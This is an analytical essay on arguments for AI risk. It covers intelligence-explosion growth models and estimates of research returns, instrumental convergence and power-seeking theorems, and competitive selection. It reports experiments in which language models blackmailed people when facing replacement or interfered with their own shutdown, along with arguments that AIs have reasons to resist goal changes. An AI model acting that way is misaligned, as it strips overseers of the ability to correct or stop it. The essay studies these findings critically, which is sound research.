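"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention all count.

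The clause about defeaters makes the conclusion conditional on the absence of many countervailing forces, but it doesn't cover diminishing returns. If improvements become too hard to find, the machines lack the ability to make them, which is different from having the ability and not using it. In that case the third premise is false.

Chalmers supports that premise with a proportionality thesis that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. According to Harris's summary of the debate, Chalmers gives the example of Alan Turing, whose small advantage in design ability over the average person was enough for him to design the computer, while the average person designed hardly anything of importance.

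If every generation of AI designs a successor that is 10% more capable, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. If each generation takes a year, that is 49 years. If the first takes a year and each later one takes 10% longer than the one before, it is more than 1,000 years. Whether there is an explosion in capability therefore depends on whether each improvement shortens or lengthens the time to the next.

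### A growth law

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work AI does with a given amount of computing power. Economists who study innovation often use a law of this form:

growth rate of A = c × (research effort)^λ × A^(−β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. λ is lower when researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as A rises.

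Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling A then doubles the research effort, so effort is proportional to A and the law becomes

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up if the returns parameter r = λ/β is above 1, stays exponential if r equals 1, and slows down if r is below 1. We can estimate r from a period when people did the research. If A and research effort both grew at steady rates, the extra effort must have just offset the extra difficulty, so r is the number of times A doubled for each doubling of effort.

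For example, take λ = 1 and r = 1.2, so β is about 0.83. After A doubles, the next doubling is 2^0.83, or about 1.78, times as hard. But effort has also doubled, so the next doubling takes 1.78/2 times as long, or about 11% less time. If r is 0.8, the next doubling is 2.38 times as hard and takes about 19% longer.

The table shows how long various gains would take if the first doubling took six months.

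| r | 32-fold gain | 1,000-fold gain | Million-fold gain | Infinite gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.0 years | 3.1 years | 4.1 years | 4.6 years |
| 1 | 2.5 years | 5 years | 10 years | Never |
| 0.8 | 3.6 years | 12 years | 82 years | Never |

If r is 1.2, infinitely many doublings take only about nine times as long as the first one. If r is 0.8, the growth rate falls but never reaches zero, and A eventually grows as the fourth power of time. Software could still become a million times as efficient, but people would have decades to adjust.

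r determines whether growth accelerates, but not how sharply. If λ is 0.5 and r is still 1.2, each doubling takes only about 6% less time than the last. At the other extreme, λ is 1 and ideas get no harder to find, so β is zero. The growth rate is then proportional to A, as in von Foerster's equation for population, with AI systems in place of people.

### Before the ceiling

The model reaches infinity because it includes no constraints that would stop growth. Real software needs some computation for any task, and experiments take time however clever the researcher is. A company that needs a month to train an AI model can't replace it with a better one every day. The infinite value applies only to an idealized system without such constraints, so a forecaster should look at the finite period before one of them starts to limit growth.

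In the model, if software can become 1,000 times as efficient before it nears a ceiling, it gets there in about 3 years instead of 5 when r is 1.2. That is substantially faster, but the growth is far from instantaneous.

The value of r is also unlikely to stay constant. Suppose it starts at 1.2 and falls gradually because β rises by one thirtieth after every doubling. Each doubling is faster than the last until the sixth, which takes 71% as long as the first. The seventh takes as long as the sixth, then doublings slow down again, and the twelfth takes as long as the first. Growth in this example accelerates at first, as the explosion argument predicts, but all 12 doublings, a 4,096-fold gain, take 4.9 years, only 13 months less than the six years they would take under steady exponential growth.

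### Estimates of r

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) compared ways to estimate such laws from records of research effort and progress in *Estimating Idea Production*. They estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, whose developers keep unusually good public records. Their research group, Epoch AI, estimated r to be above 1 for computer vision and some other kinds of software, with wide margins of error.

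These estimates must rely on rough measures of effort, such as counts of researchers or papers. Computing power for experiments grew over the same years, so it is hard to say how much of the progress came from people. Software for chess or image recognition may not get harder to improve at the same rate as large language models do.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded from evidence of this kind that r could well exceed 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) used a median of 1.2 for r and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If r is distributed uniformly over that range on a logarithmic scale, the chance that it exceeds 1 is 58%. Their simulations, which also include ceilings and a changing r, gave about a 60% chance that automating AI research would compress more than three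 years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

So the best-known estimates fall on both sides of the threshold between acceleration and slowdown. This evidence is too weak to rule out an intelligence explosion, and it doesn't support Good's claim that one would "unquestionably" occur.

### Compute as a bottleneck

AI research requires labour to come up with ideas and computing power (compute) to test them. If AI multiplies the labour while the number of chips stays the same, a lack of compute may limit progress. How much it does depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research labour and compute.

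The table assumes that labour and compute are equally important at the start, and shows how much faster research goes when only labour increases.

| σ | Ten times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times as fast | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | No cap |
| 2.6 | 4.6 | No cap |

With ten times the labour, research speeds up by much the same amount whether the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.8 or 1. With unlimited labour, an elasticity of 0.8 caps research at 16 times its old pace, while an elasticity of 1 sets no cap. A company would therefore learn little from its early experience with AI researchers about whether compute eventually stops the acceleration.

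Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, from the spending and staffing of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their baseline model gave about 2.6, which means labour can replace compute fairly easily. When they accounted for frontier experiments becoming more expensive as models grow, the estimate fell to about zero. With data from only four companies, the estimate depends on what counts as an experiment.

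Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. This is a good reply if small experiments are informative, because a tenfold gain in efficiency then lets them run ten times as many. It fails if researchers have to test ideas at the full scale of the latest models, and those models keep growing.

How to interpret an estimate of r also depends on whether compute was growing. Suppose r was 1.2 in a period when labour and compute grew together, and σ is 1. If only labour grows afterwards, research input grows as the square root of labour, so the effective r is 0.6 and growth slows. A software explosion on fixed chips would then require a historical r above 2. Anyone who quotes a value of r should say whether it already allows for fixed compute.

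### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion are extraordinary and need correspondingly strong evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite after 18. To match those dates, the growth law above would need an r of about 4.5 (with λ = 1), which is above Davidson and Houlden's range.

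One of Thorstad's reasons for doubt is that ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, an inflation-adjusted billion dollars of drug research yielded more than 40 approved drugs; by the 2000s it yielded fewer than one. Chip capacity doubled every two years between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity fell 18-fold, so companies needed far more labour and money to maintain that pace.

But r was well above 1 in the chip example. Capacity doubled about 21.5 times in those 43 years while research effort rose 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings, so r was about 5. If chips had been able to do all the research on chips, growth would have accelerated despite the steep fall in productivity. Diminishing returns prevent acceleration only if difficulty rises faster than AI adds research effort.

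A commenter on Harris's summary, citing Erdil and Besiroglu's work on explosive growth, argued that the condition that r must exceed 1 applies to software on a fixed stock of chips. If AI can also build chips and robots, better software increases the proportional rate at which the economy builds them. Growth can then accelerate even when r is below 1, unless land, energy or something else that AI can't multiply runs short. Another participant answered that Thorstad never calls diminishing returns decisive, and only asks for an argument strong enough to overcome them. That is fair, but an estimate of r is that kind of argument, and current estimates make an explosion a serious possibility without establishing it.

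Thorstad's objection to the proportionality thesis is stronger. Turing's case shows at most that a small gain in ability once had a large effect, whereas Chalmers needs this to hold at every level up to AI++. Estimates of r have the same weakness, because they come from levels of efficiency that people have already reached. A weaker claim is easier to defend, because compressing three years of progress into one requires r to stay high for only a few more doublings.

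Thorstad also cites evidence that exponential gains in hardware have produced only linear gains in performance at tasks such as chess and weather prediction. Whether the gains look linear depends partly on the scale. Chess performance is measured in Elo points, and each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds by ten, so progress that is linear in points is exponential in odds. Neither scale measures how much research an AI can do, which is the quantity the growth law requires.

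### Benthall's objections

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) starts from Bostrom's formula, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power (the effort put into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (the system's resistance to improvement). If optimisation power rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential. Benthall points out that recalcitrance may also rise in proportion to intelligence, perhaps because the system makes the easy improvements first. The growth rate is then roughly constant, so intelligence grows only linearly.

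With λ = 1, Bostrom's constant recalcitrance corresponds to r = 1 and Benthall's rising recalcitrance to r = 0.5. An accelerating growth rate would require recalcitrance to fall as intelligence rises. Both values of r are assumptions about a quantity that has to be measured, and Benthall accepts that the argument is not decisive.

Benthall's other argument is about prediction, which any intelligent system must do well. A system can improve its predictions by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting with better assumptions or getting more data. Its accuracy can't go beyond perfect, and its hardware limits its speed. Benthall also argues that it can improve its starting assumptions only by learning from data, which it has to collect from the outside world. Rewriting its own code therefore brings limited gains.

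This shows that self-improvement in software has a ceiling, but not that existing systems are near it. A system that wastes 99.9% of its computation could still become 1,000 times as efficient. AI systems at a company also don't have to improve by rewriting their own code in isolation, because the company keeps buying chips and collecting data, the two resources Benthall says a self-improving system would need.

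### A faster pace at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines a company where AI was already doing part of the research. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8). Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

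METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra progress, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help, so AI multiplied the pace by about 1.6.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why AI must have sped up researchers by much more than it sped up progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from both better software and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute half. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and compute are equally important and the elasticity of substitution between them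 (σ) is 1, tripling the pace of software progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, and Cotra suggests about ten after allowing for ideas that have since become harder to find.

The answer depends heavily on the starting estimate. If total progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same steps imply that software improves 1.8 times as fast, with a little over three times the labour. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, but such reports can be far off. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

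METR's finding is good evidence that AI now speeds up AI research, which the explosion argument requires, but we can't infer r from it. If λ is 1 and AI suddenly doubles the research effort, progress doubles at once whether r is 0.8 or 1.2. The two cases differ later, in how much harder each further improvement becomes. To estimate r, we would need to know how much effective research effort grew and how much of the progress came from software. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

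Comparing two periods also can't show whether growth is still accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that the public models alone could fit a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos, but the faster pace looks more sustained when Anthropic's internal models are included. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This finding supports a forecast for 2027, but it is compatible with r above or below 1.

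### The research that people still do

The growth law assumes that AI does all the research. According to METR, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. While people still do some essential tasks, AI's effect on research depends on how quickly it takes over those tasks. Even if r is below 1, AI taking over more tasks can accelerate progress for a while.

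The amount of work AI agents do doesn't show how far recursive self-improvement has gone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. In June 2026 the agents' total was still below the human one. But extra agent effort helps less if it goes into tasks that were not holding research back. Kwa argues that if half of a researcher's time goes into non-coding work that code can't replace, even instant coding only doubles the researcher's output.

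*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test of a task that could be such a bottleneck. Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that they had never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The AI agents could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether models can invent one.

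This is evidence that the growth law did not yet describe AI research in October 2026. The test doesn't measure r, which concerns what happens after AI can do the whole job. It is also only one test, and its standard is demanding because most new methods people try never work well enough to publish. An AI that rarely matches a successful paper might still be useful if it can make thousands of cheap attempts and recognise the good ones.

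Recognising good research ideas may be harder for AI than generating them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train AI by trial and error on tasks whose answers a program can check, but this is harder for choosing a research direction, where success is vague or takes months to confirm.

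### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI progress. As Cotra explains, Anthropic meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI's contribution to research is a plausible cause. On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing from the next day, in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

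One reason to base such a threshold on expected acceleration is that waiting to observe it clearly could mean acting too late. METR (2026) calls acceleration in capabilities a lagging measure, because nobody sees it until a finished model has the new capabilities. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold.

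Anthropic, which has access to the redacted data, said it expects the fast pace to continue. But that is a forecast, so it can't count as independent evidence that the pace will continue. It also concerns a doubling of the pace, which doesn't require r to exceed 1. If later measurements showed progress still speeding up after AI had taken over all the research, while the supply of chips stayed fixed, that would be strong evidence for an r above 1. If they showed the pace rising and then falling back under those conditions, r would probably be below 1.

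## Convergent instrumental drives

An AI that far surpassed people would still need a reason to act against them, and the power-seeking argument offers one that doesn't involve malice. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. More computing power would improve its play, so it has a reason to acquire more. It would play less chess if someone gave it a different goal, so it has a reason to protect its current one.

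Almost any other goal could replace chess in this example. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. According to this thesis, certain things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom lists five: survival, unchanged final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He also argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If both claims are true, an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi could come into conflict with people over the computers and energy it would use.

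### Omohundro's proviso

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) defines drives as tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". This definition describes a pressure on an AI's behavior but doesn't establish the outcome, because the pressure may be counteracted.

Omohundro doubts that barriers will stop an AI from changing its own code. If the change would serve the AI's goal, the AI will treat any barrier as one more problem to solve. He recommends building human values into the AI's goals instead. As the AI becomes more capable, a barrier of fixed strength becomes easier to get past, but a goal that rules out harming people does not become weaker, and the AI may get better at seeing which actions would harm them.

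Bostrom thinks the word "drive" is misleading because it suggests an urge. An instrumental goal lasts only as long as it is useful, just as most people file tax returns to stay out of trouble and would stop if filing no longer helped. Sometimes such a goal isn't useful at all. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, and stopping to gather resources would only delay it.

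Bostrom argues that even a modest goal can create an unlimited demand for resources. An AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to check the count, since some doubt always remains. As he says, this requires that checking has no downside that matters to the AI. Suppose the chance of a mistake starts at 1% and each check halves it. If the downside of a check is a millionth of the value of success, the AI stops after 13 checks. It checks forever, and so needs unlimited resources, only in the limit where checking has no downside. Bostrom expects the downside to become very small for an AI with advanced technology and no serious rivals, but accepts that rivals could change the calculation.

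### From useful to pursued

Something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many goals, but he isn't trying to become one because the time it would take is worth more to him than the money.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
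2. A wide range of agents will probably pursue power.
3. They will probably pursue so much power that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future.

Only the last claim supports a forecast of catastrophe. Thorstad says he has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which may seek power without wanting to destroy every rival, perhaps because they care at least a little about the people in them.

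One reply is that a superintelligence could get resources so easily that the drawbacks would hardly matter. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so the reply assumes something about the AI's desires. Both are partly right. Greater ability reduces the time and effort needed to take resources, whatever the agent wants. But if the agent cares about the people who would lose those resources, greater ability doesn't make their loss matter less to it.

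### What the theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the thesis into mathematics. Their method has five steps:

1. Describe the world as a finite set of states, with actions that move an agent between them. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave.
2. Give every state a reward. The full list of rewards is a reward function, which stands for a goal.
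3. Choose a discount rate γ, so that a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. A reward ten steps away counts about a thousandth as much if γ is 0.5, and about 90% as much if γ is 0.99. If γ is 1, only the average reward in the long run matters.
4. Find the optimal policy, meaning the behaviour that earns the highest possible total.
5. Swap the rewards between states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting reward functions favour each action.

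Turner and colleagues proved that when the discount factor γ is 1, optimal policies tend to lead to larger sets of long-run outcomes. If one set of outcomes contains a copy of another, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as the smaller one. Shutdown is a single outcome, whereas an agent that stays on can usually reach several, so most reward functions favour staying on.

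Suppose, as a toy case, that shutdown leads to one final outcome, while staying on lets the agent choose among three. The agent cares only about the final outcome, and the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is optimal with probability 3/4. If staying on leads to k possible outcomes, the probability is k/(k + 1), which approaches 1 as k grows.

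Turner and colleagues define a state's power as, roughly, the best result the agent can get from that state, averaged over possible reward functions. Power in this sense measures the agent's options rather than its control over people. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

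The theorem also applies to outcomes unrelated to survival. For example, an optimal robot tends not to spend the rest of its existence in the exact centre of a room, because that is only one place among many. In the theorem, shutdown is likewise only one outcome among many.

### Three limits in the theorems

The toy case assumes a perfectly competent agent, an unlimited time horizon and rewards that favour no outcome in advance. Each assumption is a limiting case, and real AI systems may be far from it.

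To see the effect of the horizon, suppose shutdown gives its reward immediately and on every later step, while staying on gives nothing for ten steps and then the reward of the agent's chosen outcome on every later step. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probability that staying on is optimal is γ¹⁰ × k/(k + 1), where γ is the discount factor and k is the number of outcomes the agent can choose from if it stays on.

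| Discount rate γ | Staying on leads to 3 outcomes | Staying on leads to 99 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26% | 35% |
| 0.99 | 68% | 90% |
| 0.999 | 74% | 98% |
| Limit of 1 | 75% | 99% |

An impatient agent usually prefers shutdown here, no matter how many outcomes it gives up. The order of the limits also matters. The probability that the agent avoids shutdown goes to zero if γ is fixed below 1 and the wait grows without bound, but it is 75% or 99% for any wait if γ goes to 1 first. Turner and colleagues also have results for every discount rate, but those require a strict symmetry between the agent's options, which the wait breaks.

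*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the assumption of perfect competence with a weaker condition called retargetability. An agent is retargetable if changing the settings that guide its decisions, such as its rewards, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, an older learning algorithm never finds its way out of the first room, so no change of rewards can make it leave. An algorithm that explores better can learn to leave when the rewards favour it. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect better training methods to produce stronger power-seeking tendencies. They also conjecture that methods that approach optimal behaviour will show the tendency after a finite time.

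Under the weaker condition, even an agent that picks one of the toy case's four final outcomes at random stays on three-quarters of the time, because three of the outcomes are in the branch where it stays on. This result doesn't depend on clever planning. Competence still matters because an agent can only choose outcomes it can reach.

The assumption about rewards matters most for forecasts, because developers don't choose goals at random. Suppose training succeeds with probability q in making an AI prefer shutdown whenever its operators ask for it, and otherwise leaves its goals to chance. The probability that staying on is optimal is then

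(1 − q) × k/(k + 1)

If q is 99%, this is 0.75% with three outcomes, 0.99% with 99, and never more than 1%, so the forecast depends almost entirely on how often training fails. A 1% failure rate could still be serious. If 100 developers each trained an AI and the failures were independent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one AI preferred to stay on.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers try to specify good rewards, but warn that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli add that an AI doesn't necessarily pursue the reward its developers trained it on, so knowing the reward isn't enough to know q.

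### Whether counting goals predicts behaviour

Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the goals it has, so an agent that values shutdown most will shut down, even if most rearrangements of its goals would make it stay on. The share of rearrangements that favor staying on is evidence about what an agent will do only if the rearrangements are about equally likely.

He also shows how much the count depends on how someone describes the world. Suppose developers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. These states might differ only in which sheep the agent counts. If Dreamland has 99 states and staying outside it leads to three outcomes, the toy calculation gives a 97% chance that entering Dreamland is optimal. If this is a good prediction, developers can easily make AI safe by adding harmless states. But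 a sensible agent might see all the Dreamland states as much the same, in which case counting states isn't a reliable way to predict whether it avoids shutdown either.

A defender of the theorems could plausibly say that most goals concern the outside world, where outcomes differ in ways that matter, but the forecast then depends on which differences an AI cares about. If the three outcomes of staying on always have equal rewards, staying on is optimal only half the time, and the same is true of 99 outcomes. The toy result therefore depends on the rewards varying independently, whereas real goals probably give similar outcomes similar values.

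Thorstad also objects that the theorems are about avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, not disempowering humanity. An AI that wanted to save whales would also try to put itself in a better position to achieve its goal. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, and say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others.

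Gallow grants Bostrom that a superintelligence's desires might be random, and uses decision theory to work out what it would then choose. In a single decision between two options, neither is more likely to be rational. In the toy case, by contrast, staying on is optimal with probability 3/4 because the agent can then pick the best of the three outcomes. If chance picked the outcome instead, the expected reward for staying on would be the average of the three, which is as likely to be below the reward for shutdown as above it (assuming a symmetric distribution), so staying on would be optimal with probability 1/2.

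Gallow does find three biases, towards leaving less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires and towards having more choices later. Some are small. In one example with three options, the option that leaves least to chance has a 38% probability of being the best, compared with 33% and 29% for the others. He also proves that in any single decision among three options of the kind he considers most realistic, each has at least a 25% chance of being chosen, so none can exceed 50%. He concludes that these biases support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe only weakly, because they aren't biases towards survival or resources as such.

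This conclusion is more convincing for resources than for survival. Taking resources can start a fight that leaves an agent with fewer choices, but an agent that has permanently shut down has no later choices. Gallow's bias towards later choices therefore somewhat supports Omohundro's claim about self-protection, but not the claim that an AI would harm people to protect itself.

### Timing and the degree of power

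Southan, Ward and Semler's *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) disputes the claim that rational agents protect their goals. An agent is irrational about means if it has a goal and fails to take the steps needed to achieve it. But an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so there is no moment when it both has the goal and fails to take those steps.

This is a good argument against calling an agent irrational just because its goals drift. It is weaker when the agent can see a change coming. If an AI wants digits of pi this morning and knows that an engineer will change its goal at noon, stopping the engineer serves a goal it has now. Bostrom's version relies on this kind of present reason. Such a reason isn't always decisive, and he gives exceptions, such as an agent that might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trade with it.

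Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis but doubts that it predicts much, because we can't always rank options by power without knowing an agent's goals. For example, it is hard to say whether an AI would gain more power from a television network, which would help it persuade people, or a chip factory, which would help it compute. Tarsney argues that the thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. This makes sense, because control of everything includes both the network and the factory. But it also means that the thesis is less informative about the AI systems people can test now than about those nobody can safely test.

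### Whether more capable agents are more coherent

These arguments treat an AI as an agent that pursues consistent goals. Omohundro expects AI to become more like this, and his reasoning is itself a limit argument. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, using up fuel without ending up anywhere better by their own standards. Omohundro argues that an AI able to improve itself would look for all such flaws and remove them, and that in the limit it would behave like the rational agent of economic theory.

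He adds the condition that removing the flaws doesn't take too many resources. Bostrom points out that an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses little if nobody is around to exploit them, and it saves the effort of fixing them. Suppose an inconsistency costs an AI $10 a year and would cost $1,000 to remove. Removing it pays only if the AI expects to operate for more than a century. An agent could become more coherent for a while and then stop, once fixing the remaining flaws would take more than it saved.

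Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) also argues that we don't know how strongly AI is pushed towards pursuing goals, or how strong that push must be to make it dangerous. Knowing the direction of the push therefore doesn't settle whether the result will be dangerous. An AI might be consistent enough to manage a warehouse but not to carry out a secret plan over several years.

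Two experiments on coherence gave differing results. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, then tested how well a single scale of value explained the choices. More capable models were more consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes showed circular preferences, like those in the three-cities example, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. Larger models also expressed more opposition to having their values changed.

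*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Hägele, Gema and colleagues, examined models' mistakes instead of their preferences. They gave models the same tasks many times and divided the errors into bias, which goes in a consistent direction, and variance, which differs from one attempt to the next. They defined incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. Incoherence rose as models reasoned or acted for longer. The effect of model size depended on the experiment, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent. Hägele and colleagues take these results as a reason to expect failures that resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

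The results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. A person can rank 500 outcomes consistently and still make erratic mistakes in a long calculation. Incoherence can also rise while a model becomes more reliable, because it is the share of error that comes from variance. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.20 from bias and 0.20 from variance, while a larger model has 0.02 from bias and 0.06 from variance. The larger model's incoherence is 75%, compared with 50% for the small one, even though both kinds of error are lower.

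Consistent survey answers are also weak evidence of a drive. A model could learn a consistent ranking of outcomes from human-written text without acting to bring about the ones it ranks highest. Erratic mistakes don't rule out a drive, because an agent that often fails can still keep trying. The power-seeking argument depends on models continuing to pursue a goal over long periods and when circumstances change, which neither experiment measured directly.

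### Tests of recent models

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested whether models act to protect themselves or their goals. They placed 16 models in fictional companies as agents with access to email. In some versions, the company planned to replace the model or had goals that conflicted with the model's instructions. Models from every developer in the study sometimes took harmful actions such as blackmail, and the highest blackmail rate in one version was 96%.

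This is evidence that threats and conflicting goals can produce the behaviour Omohundro described. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to leave few harmless options. The models may also have been role-playing. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that the situation was a test. This difference counts against the idea that the blackmail was only role-playing, though a model's statements may not reveal what caused its behaviour.

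*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, reports tests in which models learned that a shutdown would interrupt their work on simple problems. Some models interfered with the shutdown, in up to 97% of runs in one setting, though the rate depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an earlier version of the test in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). When they made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the work, the models they tested stopped interfering.

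Their result suggests that those models were trying to finish the task and had misjudged which instruction came first. Trying to finish a task still gives a model an instrumental reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't finish after it stops running. But a clear instruction was enough to counteract that reason, which fits Omohundro's proviso. Whether an instruction would be enough for a far more capable AI depends on whether training makes following instructions one of the AI's goals or leaves instructions as obstacles to those goals.

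## What competition selects for in the long run

Even if one developer trains an AI that reliably follows instructions, another may train one that is slightly less scrupulous and slightly more profitable. According to the selection argument, the second kind will take over, even if no AI seeks power. Under lasting competition, agents that sacrifice something to become more competitive gain on agents that don't. So anything that doesn't help an agent compete eventually disappears, including human control over AI and perhaps human values.

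The blogger Scott Alexander popularized this argument in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He uses Moloch, an ancient god to whom parents supposedly sacrificed their children, as a name for any process that makes people give up what they value in order to compete. In one of his examples, rats on an island with plenty of food spend their spare time making art. Once the population grows and food becomes scarce, rats that give up art to look for food leave more offspring, and after enough generations no rat makes art.

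### What competes

Selection can act on firms, states, AI systems or values, and a result about one of these need not hold for the others.

| What competes | How a type spreads | What selection favours |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | The firm grows, or rivals copy it | High sales and low costs |
| States | The state grows, conquers others or serves as a model | Economic and military strength |
| AI systems | Developers keep the system, copy it or build on it | Being useful, seeming useful and being hard to switch off |
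| Values | Their holders gain resources or win converts | Whatever makes the holders richer, stronger or more persuasive |

Selection among products can give people what they want. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes how Microsoft used its monopoly to promote Internet Explorer, but users still abandoned it for faster and more secure browsers.

In the 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes labour, the values that direct it and the things valued. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the labour, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. Carlsmith thinks human labour can't compete with advanced AI in the long run. Human values might still compete if AIs work for people as the guard works for the parents.

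### How fast selection works

Suppose two types both grow exponentially, and the fitter type's growth rate is higher by s. If the fitter type's share of the total is x, its odds are x/(1 − x). After t years, these have grown by a factor of

e^(st)

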